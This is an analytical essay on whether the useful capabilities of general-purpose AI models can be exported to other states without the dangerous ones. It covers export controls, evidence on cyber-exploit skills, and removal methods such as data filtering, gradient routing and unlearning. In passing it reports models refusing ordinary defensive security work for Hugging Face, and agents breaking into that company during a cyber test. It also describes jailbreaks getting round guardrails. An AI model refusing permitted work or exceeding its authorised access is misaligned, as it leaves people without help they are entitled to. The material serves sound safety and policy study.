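# Whether the useful capabilities of general-purpose AI can be transferred to other states without the dangerous ones

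## What can be transferred, and what separating capabilities would mean

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can perform many kinds of task, such as translating a contract, repairing a program and planning a laboratory experiment. Some of these abilities could also help someone cause serious harm. A model that finds software flaws in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker, and abilities in biology, intelligence analysis and military planning raise similar worries. Governments deciding whether to share such models abroad therefore want to know whether they can transfer the useful abilities to another state without the dangerous ones.

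Japan made one such request in May 2026. Its government was negotiating with Anthropic, an American AI company, for access to Claude Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding flaws in web browsers and other software, according to Japan Today's *Japan seeks access to Anthropic AI amid cyberattack concerns*. Japan wanted to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks, including ones it attributes to China and Russia. It also hoped to gain expertise in AI development, which is a different request from using a model for defence.

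Checking government software for flaws is ordinary work. The US government's cyber agency uses Mythos to scan government code for severe flaws, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Paypers' *India tests banking systems against Mythos AI threat* reports that Indian officials have been testing public software for weaknesses, including the national identity programme, Aadhaar, and the government's authentication systems.

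A model that helps Japan find flaws in its public systems would also help it find flaws in other countries' systems. Governments run much of the same software as everyone else, so a browser flaw that a Japanese agency finds on its own machines exists on other countries' machines until someone patches it. The agency could also use the model to scan code that belongs to others. Washington may tolerate that side effect when an ally asks for the model, but it would view a request for the same model from Beijing quite differently.

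### One model, one set of weights

To build a credit-scoring model for a bank, developers collect past cases with known outcomes and train the model to reproduce those outcomes. If they want a model for another job, they usually start again from scratch. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with general-purpose models, which developers start building without a particular job in mind. For a language model, they hide some of the words in a large amount of text and train the model to fill them in. The hidden words are the right answers, so nobody has to label the text. To fill the gaps well, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it then uses for tasks that nobody trained it to do.

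This first stage is pretraining. Developers then train the model further on particular tasks, such as coding, or on how to respond to requests. This later training includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after pretraining. But as Wang and colleagues argue, most of these techniques leave the model relying on one internal representation for everything it does.

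Physically, that representation consists of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever loads them in order to fix a tax office's website also loads the numbers that serve every other task. A developer cannot delete hacking from the file as one deletes a program from a computer, because no part of the file carries that label. (Whether a developer can get the same result by training the model differently is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

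Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should regulate a model's uses and effects rather than the model itself. That advice is reasonable within one country but harder to follow across a border, because the supplier's government has little authority over what happens in the receiving country.

### Five things a state can hand over

"Exporting AI" can mean that a state supplies chips, weights, hosted access, technical know-how or a model's outputs, and the state keeps much more control over some of these than others after the transfer.

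Chips contain no AI capabilities themselves, and their owner can use them to train or run any model they choose. They appeal to suppliers because they are physical objects. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 think-tank brief, contrasts them with data, algorithms and finished models, which people can share with almost no effort. Legal control over a chip can continue after the sale. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, released a rule on foreign data centres that already hold American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a centre needs a new authorisation if it starts to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other states. Practical control is weaker. CFG noted in 2024 that chips then in use could not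 be switched off remotely, so sellers had to rely on paperwork and the buyer's honesty.

A supplier that transfers a model's weights gives up almost all control over the model. The recipient can copy the file, run the model on its own machines, where nobody else sees the requests, and fine-tune it for its own purposes. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning requires no knowledge of how the original developer built the model. A licence may forbid resale or military use, but the supplier will struggle to detect a breach and cannot shut the model off if it does. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which transfers these open-weight models to every state at once. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* highlights the 2026 safety report's finding that misuse of such models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

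Hosted access keeps the weights on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The foreign user sends requests and gets answers, and the supplier can log the requests, refuse some of them or close the account. Anthropic first gave about 50 mostly American organisations access to Mythos in April 2026. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to Goel's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company statement in Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI*.

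A government that checks its identity system with a foreign company's model may reveal the system's weaknesses to that company, and it comes to depend on a service that someone else can end. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes the agency in November 2026 starting slowly, with limited datasets in an isolated environment, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", as ministry sources put it. Monitoring reassures the supplier, but it gives the recipient a reason to want the model's weights instead.

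Know-how is the knowledge engineers carry in their heads, such as how to prepare training data, how to keep thousands of chips working on one training run, and which methods have failed. The second half of Japan's request falls into this category. Nobody can take know-how back once people have learned it, though it does become outdated in a field that moves this fast. It also helps with a dangerous model as readily as with a harmless one.

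In the narrowest kind of transfer, the supplier runs the model itself and shares only its outputs, such as a software patch or a list of flaws. Some foreign organisations would apparently have accepted something like this when Anthropic restricted Mythos, since Goel mentions requests for briefings on vulnerabilities alongside requests for access. The supplier can review each output before sending it, which gives it more control than any other transfer allows, but it has no control afterwards. A list of unpatched flaws, for example, could be used to attack the systems that have them. A recipient with a large number of outputs can also train its own model on them to copy the original's abilities, a technique known as distillation.

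### Absent or blocked

Separating useful capabilities from dangerous ones can mean that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so that it cannot, for example, write a working exploit no matter who asks or how. It can also mean that the model has the ability but something blocks its use.

Developers who want a model to lack a dangerous capability use capability removal. They can leave material on a dangerous subject out of the training data (data filtering), or train a finished model further to try to erase what it has learned (unlearning). Developers who want to block the use of a capability the model may still have add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account.

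Anthropic's Fable 5 is a clear case of blocking. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes it as a version of Mythos with guardrails that prevent its use for cybersecurity. A jailbreak, meaning a way around the guardrails, would give a user access to abilities the model still has. The Reuters reporter Aditya Soni wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI, the main US government centre for testing AI models, versions with the guardrails stripped back so that it can look for national security risks. This would have little point if the guardrails had removed the abilities.

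A rough test of whether a dangerous capability is absent is to remove every safeguard and check whether the model still lacks it. Even then, absence is a matter of degree, because a recipient that holds the weights can try to train the missing skill back in. If an afternoon of fine-tuning would restore the skill, governments should not treat it as absent.

Blocking a capability is often enough to stop a private individual. Someone who is refused help with an exploit can try a jailbreak, but they have limited money, have to worry about the police, and probably lack the hardware to retrain a leading model even if they have its weights. A state has data centres, salaried engineers and an intelligence service that can open accounts under false names, and it need not fear prosecution for breaking the terms of service. It also mixes purposes in a way individuals seldom do. The office that patches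 the tax system and the unit that breaks into foreign networks answer to the same government, and a supplier that licenses a model to one cannot easily tell whether the other is using it.

Unlike an anonymous hacker, however, a state is identifiable and has other dealings with the supplier's government. An ally that broke an agreement on the use of a model would therefore risk much else that it values. The case for requiring that the dangerous capabilities be absent from the model grows stronger as trust in the recipient falls. It is strongest when the weights are transferred, because the recipient can then try to train the refusals away, and the supplier's filters and account checks no longer apply.

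### The legal terms

EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that serve both civil and military purposes. A general-purpose model plainly fits the ordinary meaning of those words. Because a laptop does too, the law uses lists and technical specifications rather than the broad definition alone.

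Export controls require a licence to send a listed item abroad, and the applicant normally has to state who will use it, where and for what. Catch-all provisions extend the requirement to unlisted items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that authorities may treat an AI model as "software" or as "technology", but that controls on unlisted software generally cover only software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. A general-purpose model does not fit that test well. Software in the public domain is also generally exempt. Services have been another gap, because BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing power exports nothing, since it ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the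 November rule, which also rescinded the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, as a significant departure from that advice.

A deemed export takes place without anything crossing a border. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not cover people who have become US citizens or permanent residents. A laboratory in California may therefore need a licence to show controlled code to a foreign colleague in the same office. The US directive of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also applied "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*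 (2026).

### Allies, neutral states and rivals

An ally is a state tied to the supplier by a defence treaty or by shared intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that when OpenAI, another American developer, wanted foreign governments to use its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber, it began with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A rival is a state whose use of a dangerous capability the supplier most wants to prevent. For the United States that is chiefly China, and for China it is chiefly the United States. A neutral state is bound to neither side and may buy from both.

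These labels can change after a transfer. EU law lets exporters send many dual-use items to ten friendly destinations under a general authorisation, and Russia was an eligible destination until the EU removed it in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. When that happens, an exporter can stop the next shipment and a host can close an account, but the recipient keeps any model weights already delivered.

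A transfer also does not always stay with its first recipient. When the United States tightened controls on chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became larger importers of the most advanced American chips relative to other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy such chips but could apparently still rent time on them in data centres in nearby countries. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled onward. The November rule responds by extending scrutiny beyond the direct customer to the companies it serves and their ultimate parents, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for those four countries and Brazil, none of which is itself on the US list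 of arms-embargoed states.

A model can spread further more easily. Its weights can be sent as a file, and Brockmann notes that export authorities find such intangible transfers much harder to detect than shipments of goods. An ally with poor computer security can therefore lose the supplier's weights to a rival. If the supplier hosts the model instead, the rival needs a borrowed account or a front company to use it, and with enough of the model's answers it can try to train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Engineers also take know-how with them when they change jobs.

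There are four competing positions on whether a state can transfer only the useful capabilities. According to the bundling argument, useful and dangerous capabilities cannot be separated, so transferring one also transfers the other. Some researchers disagree, maintaining that developers can leave dangerous skills out of an exported model while keeping most of what makes it useful. Advocates of controlled access would keep the weights at home and give other states only supervised use of the model. Others doubt that withholding capabilities achieves much, at least against a rival that can build or copy a comparable model.

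## The argument that useful and dangerous capabilities come as one

People who think that nobody can separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones seldom set out their reasoning in steps. In steps, the bundling argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is useful because it has broad abilities, such as writing code, reasoning through a problem and working for hours without help.
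2. Dangerous tasks, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, draw on the same broad abilities.
3. A developer cannot make a model incapable of the dangerous tasks without losing much of what makes it useful.
4. A state that receives a useful model can apply its abilities to whatever task it likes.
5. Therefore, a state that receives the useful capabilities receives the dangerous ones too.

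Few people dispute the first two premises. The argument depends mostly on the third, which does not follow from the first two because two tasks can share most of their requirements and still differ in some part that a developer could leave out. Advocates of supervised access instead reject the fourth premise, since a supplier that keeps the model's weights can refuse requests.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two scholars of arms control, put the argument forcefully in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Their main subject is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most economically valuable work, but they apply their analysis to current systems as well. Such a system could adapt to almost any mental task, they argue, so it would serve economic planning and military strategy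 "using the same underlying systems". They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civil and military uses look alike and run through both the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors could not check an agreement without seeing secrets that no state would show them. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job, because they could visit a power plant without learning much about the rest of a country's forces. (The common remark that AI has no equivalent of weapons-grade uranium makes a related point.)

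Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to trade. The systems that make companies more productive can also speed up intelligence analysis and military planning, so "ordinary commercial access can become a strategic transfer".

People accept the third premise for different reasons. In the strong version of the argument, the useful and dangerous tasks are the same. In the middle version, the tasks differ, but training that raises general ability also raises dangerous ability. In the weak version, a developer might separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, but no exporter could certify the result.

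### Finding a flaw to fix it or to exploit it

Software security is the usual example for the strong version of this argument, because defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw. OpenAI writes that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

This overlap hindered defenders in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber skills. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models refused to help Hugging Face with important defensive work, and that the company switched to open-weight models.

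Saebo and colleagues built a set of 430 tasks to study where defence becomes attack. They divide work on a flaw into three stages: the model explains the flaw, then produces a proof of concept (an input showing that the flaw is real), and then produces an exploit, which uses the flaw to take over a machine or steal from it. One of their examples is a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. The explanation is that one PHP function handles errors badly and can write data outside its proper area of memory. The proof of concept makes PHP crash. The exploit gives an attacker a remote shell, which lets them type commands on the server from elsewhere.

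To fix a flaw, a defender needs an explanation of it and often a proof of concept, which helps in checking whether the patch works. Most repairs do not need the exploit. The hard cases are proofs of concept that could almost be used as weapons, so three security experts graded each proof of concept from 1 to 4. Grade 1 means it shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw, and grade 4 means it does the damage itself or would after trivial changes.

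To test the grades, Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept to start from. For the 27 flaws at grade 4, the proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26. For the 24 flaws at grade 3, it raised them from 14 to 17. Experts can therefore say only roughly when a proof of concept becomes a weapon. Any two of them gave a proof of concept the same grade about half the time, and they agreed 82% of the time on whether it belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale.

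One AI model can be much worse than another at attacking software but nearly as good at repairing it, which would not happen if attack and repair were one task. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, asked three AI systems to attack and repair 209 publicly known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while GPT-5.3-Codex, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs. The balance between attacks and repairs differs too much between the two models to be due to chance, although chance could explain why GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in slightly more repairs than attacks. An attack counted as a success if it reproduced observable signs of an exploit, which need not mean taking over a machine.

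These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the two tasks are identical. They are less reassuring to an exporter, who wants a model that repairs well and attacks badly, because a model that succeeds in 161 of 209 attacks is still good at attacking.

Anthropic briefly had a model that came close to offering a useful cybersecurity capability without the dangerous one. In March 2026 it described Claude Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when testers asked the model to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

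To refute the strong version conclusively, a model would have to repair flaws well but be unable to build exploits, even after testers removed its safeguards and tried hard to elicit them. Opus 4.6 comes close enough to show that the strong version is false as a general claim about security work. A narrower claim still holds, because finding flaws is the same task for attackers and defenders.

Even some people who want AI to learn hacking expect that defensive capabilities can be separated from offensive ones. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need AI agents that can attack. They would confine those agents to monitored test environments and distil the findings into "defensive-only agents". This proposal assumes that such agents are possible, which is the point in dispute.

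### Ordinary military work

The strong version of the argument is more convincing outside cybersecurity. Armies move fuel, translate intercepted messages, compare photographs and draft plans. Freight companies and newspapers do much the same work for other reasons, and a model needs the same skills to help any of them. Translation is one of these skills, and no list of dangerous capabilities would include it.

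Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Mind the Gap*. They complained that debate about dual-use models had narrowed to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while defence contractors were already offering commercial AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. One contractor, Primer Technologies, advertised a platform that would take in publicly available material and write targeting reports. Khlaaf and colleagues also cited Gospel and Lavender, AI targeting systems used in the war in Gaza, as a precedent for errors that kill civilians, although neither is a general-purpose model.

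They trace the danger to training data, and above all to the personal information in it, which can help a military user identify and track people. They conclude that developers should remove personal data from commercial models, and that armed forces may need to keep their own systems apart from such models. This is itself a proposal to separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones, and it would probably solve only part of the problem. An intelligence service has its own files on the people it is watching, and it can give the model intercepted messages and ask who is meeting whom. A model that reads well can do this without having memorised anybody's address.

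Later writers extended the argument to other kinds of work. Vaynman and Volpe point out that software for managing supply chains can also coordinate swarms of drones, and they expect AI to cut the time it takes to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours. Their historical evidence is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly observes that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

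A control list can cover some military AI. CFG contrasts general-purpose systems with smaller, specialised models whose military use is defined and limited, and a regulator could describe such a model in a list. But a regulator could not list a general capability, such as being good at logistics, without also covering much of the software industry.

But help with logistics may not make a model dangerous, since trucks and spreadsheets also help armies and states sell them widely. Better logistics might decide a war, but it would not by itself let a buyer break into a power grid or build a pathogen. The argument from ordinary military use therefore rules out complete separation, but a developer might still be able to hold back the most dangerous skills. Developers cannot remove the military uses of logistics or translation, because these uses involve no separate military skill. A supplier worried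 about a rival's army can only choose who gets the model and on what terms.

Arms control might still limit what armies do with AI. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre compared AI to electricity and thought that attempts to stop its spread would probably fail, but that states could prohibit some military applications. Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments make military systems look different from civilian ones. They note that American and Soviet missiles and space rockets were launched in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood above ground. Special hardware or markers in military AI might similarly help inspectors distinguish it from civilian AI, though neither would stop an army from using an ordinary civilian model.

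### Training that raises both

Defenders of the middle version claim that any training that makes a model better at useful work also makes it better at dangerous work, whether or not the developer intends this. They can still accept that repairing a program and attacking it are different tasks.

The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are much-discussed evidence for this argument. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the model for the company, write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

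Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits for the Firefox flaws on which Opus 4.6 had produced two. Anthropic also runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets. The fifth level means complete control over what the program does next.

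Gradual progress can produce a jump like this because an exploit is a chain of steps that all have to work. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time completes about one attempt in 1,000. A later model that gets each step right nine times in ten completes about one in three. A developer can make this improvement without training the model specifically on attacks.

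In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, beren (2026) doubts Anthropic's account and suspects that the gains came from explicit and serious reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, rather than from a research breakthrough or larger-scale pretraining. Anthropic's statement deserves more weight, because the company knows how it trained the model and beren is guessing. But the word "explicitly" in that statement allows for indirect training. A model that learns to program by fixing real bugs will fix some security bugs along the way, and its developer could still truthfully deny having trained it to hack.

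OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another general-purpose model, appeared soon afterwards with similar or slightly better cyber skills, according to Saebo and colleagues. One would expect this if such skills come with general progress, but also if both companies had trained for them.

If beren is right, a developer could avoid much of the danger by leaving the special training out of an export model. But if Anthropic is right, the danger came from coding ability, which few customers would agree to give up. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip describes coding as a fully general capability because people can solve so many kinds of problems by writing programs.

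### What a correlation between models can show

A simple formula helps to show how much turns on the strength of the link. Suppose that researchers score many models on general ability and on some dangerous ability, and express both scores in standard deviations from the average. They could then write:

danger = r × general ability + √(1 − r²) × specific part

Here r is the correlation between the two scores, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. The specific part is whatever makes a model better or worse at the dangerous task than its general ability would suggest. It has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is independent of general ability. The square root keeps the danger score on the same scale as the others, since r² and 1 − r² add up to 1.

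If a model's general ability is 2 standard deviations above the mean and r is 0.9, its expected danger is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. For its danger to be 0, the specific part has to cancel that 1.8. The specific part is weighted by only √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.436, so it must be about 4.1 standard deviations below the mean. If specific parts follow a bell curve, roughly one model in 55,000 would have one that low.

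With r at 0.5, the expected danger score is 1.0 and the specific part is multiplied by about 0.866. The specific part then needs to be only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean to bring the danger score to 0, which would happen in roughly one model in eight. Both values of r are illustrative, and researchers have to estimate the real one from test scores. A danger score of 0 is also only the average for the models in the sample, so if the average model can already write exploits, an exporter would need a lower score.

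The 4.1 measures how rarely such a model would turn up by accident if developers kept training models as they do now, not how hard it would be to build one on purpose. Developers generally want strong coding skills and train on much of the same text. If few of them try to lower hacking skill alone, their models' scores are little evidence of what would happen if they did.

Schools offer a comparison. Pupils who do well in history tend to do well in chemistry, partly because able pupils do well in most subjects and partly because everyone takes both. A school that stopped teaching chemistry could still produce good historians who knew very little chemistry, even if the two skills were strongly correlated at other schools, though its ablest pupils could learn chemistry quickly from a textbook.

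A high correlation between general ability and hacking skill, even r = 0.9, has two possible causes. General ability may produce hacking skill, as Anthropic's account of Mythos suggests. In that case, leaving security material out of the training data would do little to reduce hacking skill, because a strong model could work out attacks from its knowledge of code. Or stronger models may have been trained on more security material, in which case leaving it out would weaken the correlation.

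A developer could test the middle version for a particular dangerous skill by training two models identically, except for trying to suppress that skill in one of them. Testers would then turn off all safeguards and compare the two models on useful and dangerous tasks. If the model with the attempted suppression lost the dangerous skill but kept its general ability, that would refute the middle version for that skill by showing that training does not have to raise both together.

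Anthropic reports that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. Opus 4.7 is weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it is also less capable in general, so comparing the two cannot show whether the effort worked. In the test by Heldt and colleagues, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 167 of the 209 attacks but only 120 of the repairs, whereas an exporter would want a model to be better at repairs than attacks. However, the test did not require a full exploit, so Anthropic's effort may have reduced more advanced skills that the test did not measure.

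### Separation that nobody can certify

In the weak version of the bundling argument, a developer may be able to remove a dangerous skill, but the exporter still has to convince a licensing officer that it is gone. This is difficult because tests can show what a model did without showing the most it could do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) holds that putting an upper bound on an AI's capabilities "is not currently feasible".

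A model's score depends on how hard the testers try, since better instructions, extra tools or fine-tuning may bring out an ability that an earlier test missed. Human help can also raise the score. In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, the open-weight model MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote exploits for 11 of the 24 grade 3 flaws on its own and for 18 when it started from a proof of concept. A foreign state may well employ people who can supply a proof of concept, in which case a test of the model alone would understate what the state could do with it.

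Some people who want to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities consider it an open question whether these can be separated from useful ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a research question whether developers could train highly capable models that are safe to release openly, for example because nobody could fine-tune or jailbreak them into doing dangerous tasks.

Refuting the weak version would require a test in which skilled teams with the weights, plenty of money and several months fail to get the dangerous skill out of the model, and other teams keep failing after the export. Even then, nobody could rule out every method that might be invented later. If certifying means proving, the weak version is true of every model and of most other dual-use goods. An officer who licenses the sale of a machine tool cannot prove that the buyer will never make missile parts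 with it, and has to judge the risk instead.

Still, a state that holds the weights can keep trying new methods on them for years, which is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence about weights than about machine tools.

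## The argument that dangerous skills can be left out of an exported model

Supporters of capability removal reject the third premise of the bundling argument, that a developer cannot make a model incapable of dangerous tasks without losing much of what makes it useful. They can accept that dangerous and useful tasks both draw on reasoning and coding. But some dangerous tasks also require knowledge that few customers would miss. Making a biological weapon, for example, requires knowing which organisms are suitable and how to produce them, which a bank or a tax office does not need to know.

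Sometimes a dangerous skill requires extra practice rather than extra knowledge. A programmer can repair software for 30 years without ever writing an exploit, and would probably be slow and clumsy at a first attempt. Language models acquire much of their knowledge from pretraining text and get their practice later, when developers set them tasks and reward success. A developer can therefore try to withhold the knowledge, the practice or both.

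The argument is strongest for subjects that are narrow, hard to work out from general knowledge and of little use to ordinary customers. Biological weapons fit that description fairly well, software exploits fit it less well, and translation and logistics do not fit it at all.

Removal matters most when a supplier hands over a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance*, a study of removal for open-weight models by the research group EleutherAI, points out that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only while users reach the model through a service that its developer monitors.

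### Filtering what the model reads

The simplest way to prevent a model from learning a subject is to leave that subject out of its training data. Developers define the material they want to exclude and build a classifier, a program that scores how likely each document is to contain it. They drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold and pretrain the model on the rest. They have to decide to filter before pretraining begins, and if the filter turns out to be poor, they have to train the model again.

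*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the method at Anthropic on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no documents already marked as harmful or harmless, so they had one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write some. They then compared several kinds of classifier on these documents. Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate, but running it over an entire training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the job was nearly as accurate.

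The ranking did not hold on real data. When Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second check on the documents that the small classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased weapons knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. They ended up using the small classifier alone.

To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models were trained on the same number of documents. This is close to the paired comparison that could refute the middle version of the bundling argument, which holds that training for general ability also raises dangerous ability.

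On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

The result counts against the middle version, at least for this kind of knowledge, but it is modest. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge to remove, and filtering left two thirds of that. A leading model would start with far more. Developers can lower the threshold to remove more documents, but Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damages the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, which a foreign hospital or drug company would want.

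### Confining a subject to one part of the network

Filters miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the documents it should. But more than half of what it flags is harmless, and a developer who uses it has to discard over 8% of the training data. A more lenient filter would keep some of that text but let more dangerous material through.

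Gradient routing lets developers keep text about a dangerous subject in the training data. They control which part of the network stores the knowledge, then delete that part. They have to create this separate part during training because an ordinary model doesn't have one.

Training normally works by having the model predict the next piece of text and then adjusting all its weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The gradient is the calculation of how to adjust each weight. Shilov and colleagues, working with Anthropic, intervene in this process as follows:

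1. They reserve a small share of the weights in each layer of the network for the subject they want to remove.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, they adjust only the reserved weights.
3. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, they switch the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
4. They train normally on everything whose label is uncertain.
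5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

An earlier version of the method, tested in *Gradient Routing* (2024), used a very crude label, a list of 20 words and word fragments connected with virology, such as "COVID", "genome" and "vaccine". Researchers directed what a model with 0.7 billion weights learned from these terms to a reserved part of its network, then deleted that part. They measured the model's loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Even after they retrained the model on virology, its loss was 0.182 higher on hazardous biology texts, compared with 0.032 higher on general educational texts.

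A short list of words can work because the sorting partly reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then trying to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had instead used a filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The leakage also shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million weights to 64 million.

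A more realistic test of gradient routing used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million weights. The goal was to remove biology, which accounted for 3.7% of the text. The test compared gradient routing with two filters, a weak one that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given level of general knowledge, the model trained with gradient routing had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. It also had more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. But it needed 5 or 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability as a model trained in the ordinary way.

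A government that wants a strong model at home and a safer one for export can get both from a single training run with gradient routing, because the developer can save a copy before deleting the reserved weights. With data filtering, the developer would have to pretrain two models. Gradient routing still requires an early decision, since someone has to reserve the weights and label the text before pretraining starts.

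This does not yet prove that the method would work on a leading model. The Wikipedia model was thousands of times smaller, and Shilov and colleagues judged it too small for meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities, so they measured only how well it predicted text. They also removed a whole school subject, whereas a weapons inspector would care about a much smaller body of material mixed into legitimate science, which may be a good deal harder to separate out.

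### Treating a finished model

A developer who has already trained a model can try unlearning, which means training it further so that it gets worse on text about the dangerous subject while staying as good as possible on ordinary text. One way is to run the usual training backwards on the dangerous text, adjusting the weights to make the model's predictions worse. Another is to find where the model represents the subject internally and disrupt that representation.

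Unlearning takes little compute because it does not repeat pretraining, and a supplier can apply it to an existing model even after a foreign government has asked for that model. But it often seems to hide knowledge rather than erase it. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had unlearned biology, it recovered the subject after about a seventh as much text as their own model needed. Chen and colleagues add that unlearning can damage useful abilities.

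Distillation is a possible remedy. The developer makes the original model unlearn the subject, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the original's answers. The new model cannot copy any dangerous knowledge that remains in the original's weights but no longer appears in its answers.

This lets the developer decide after the first model is finished, but it requires a second large training run. The copy may also be weaker than the original. If the unlearning was incomplete, the original's answers will contain traces of the subject, and the copy may learn from them.

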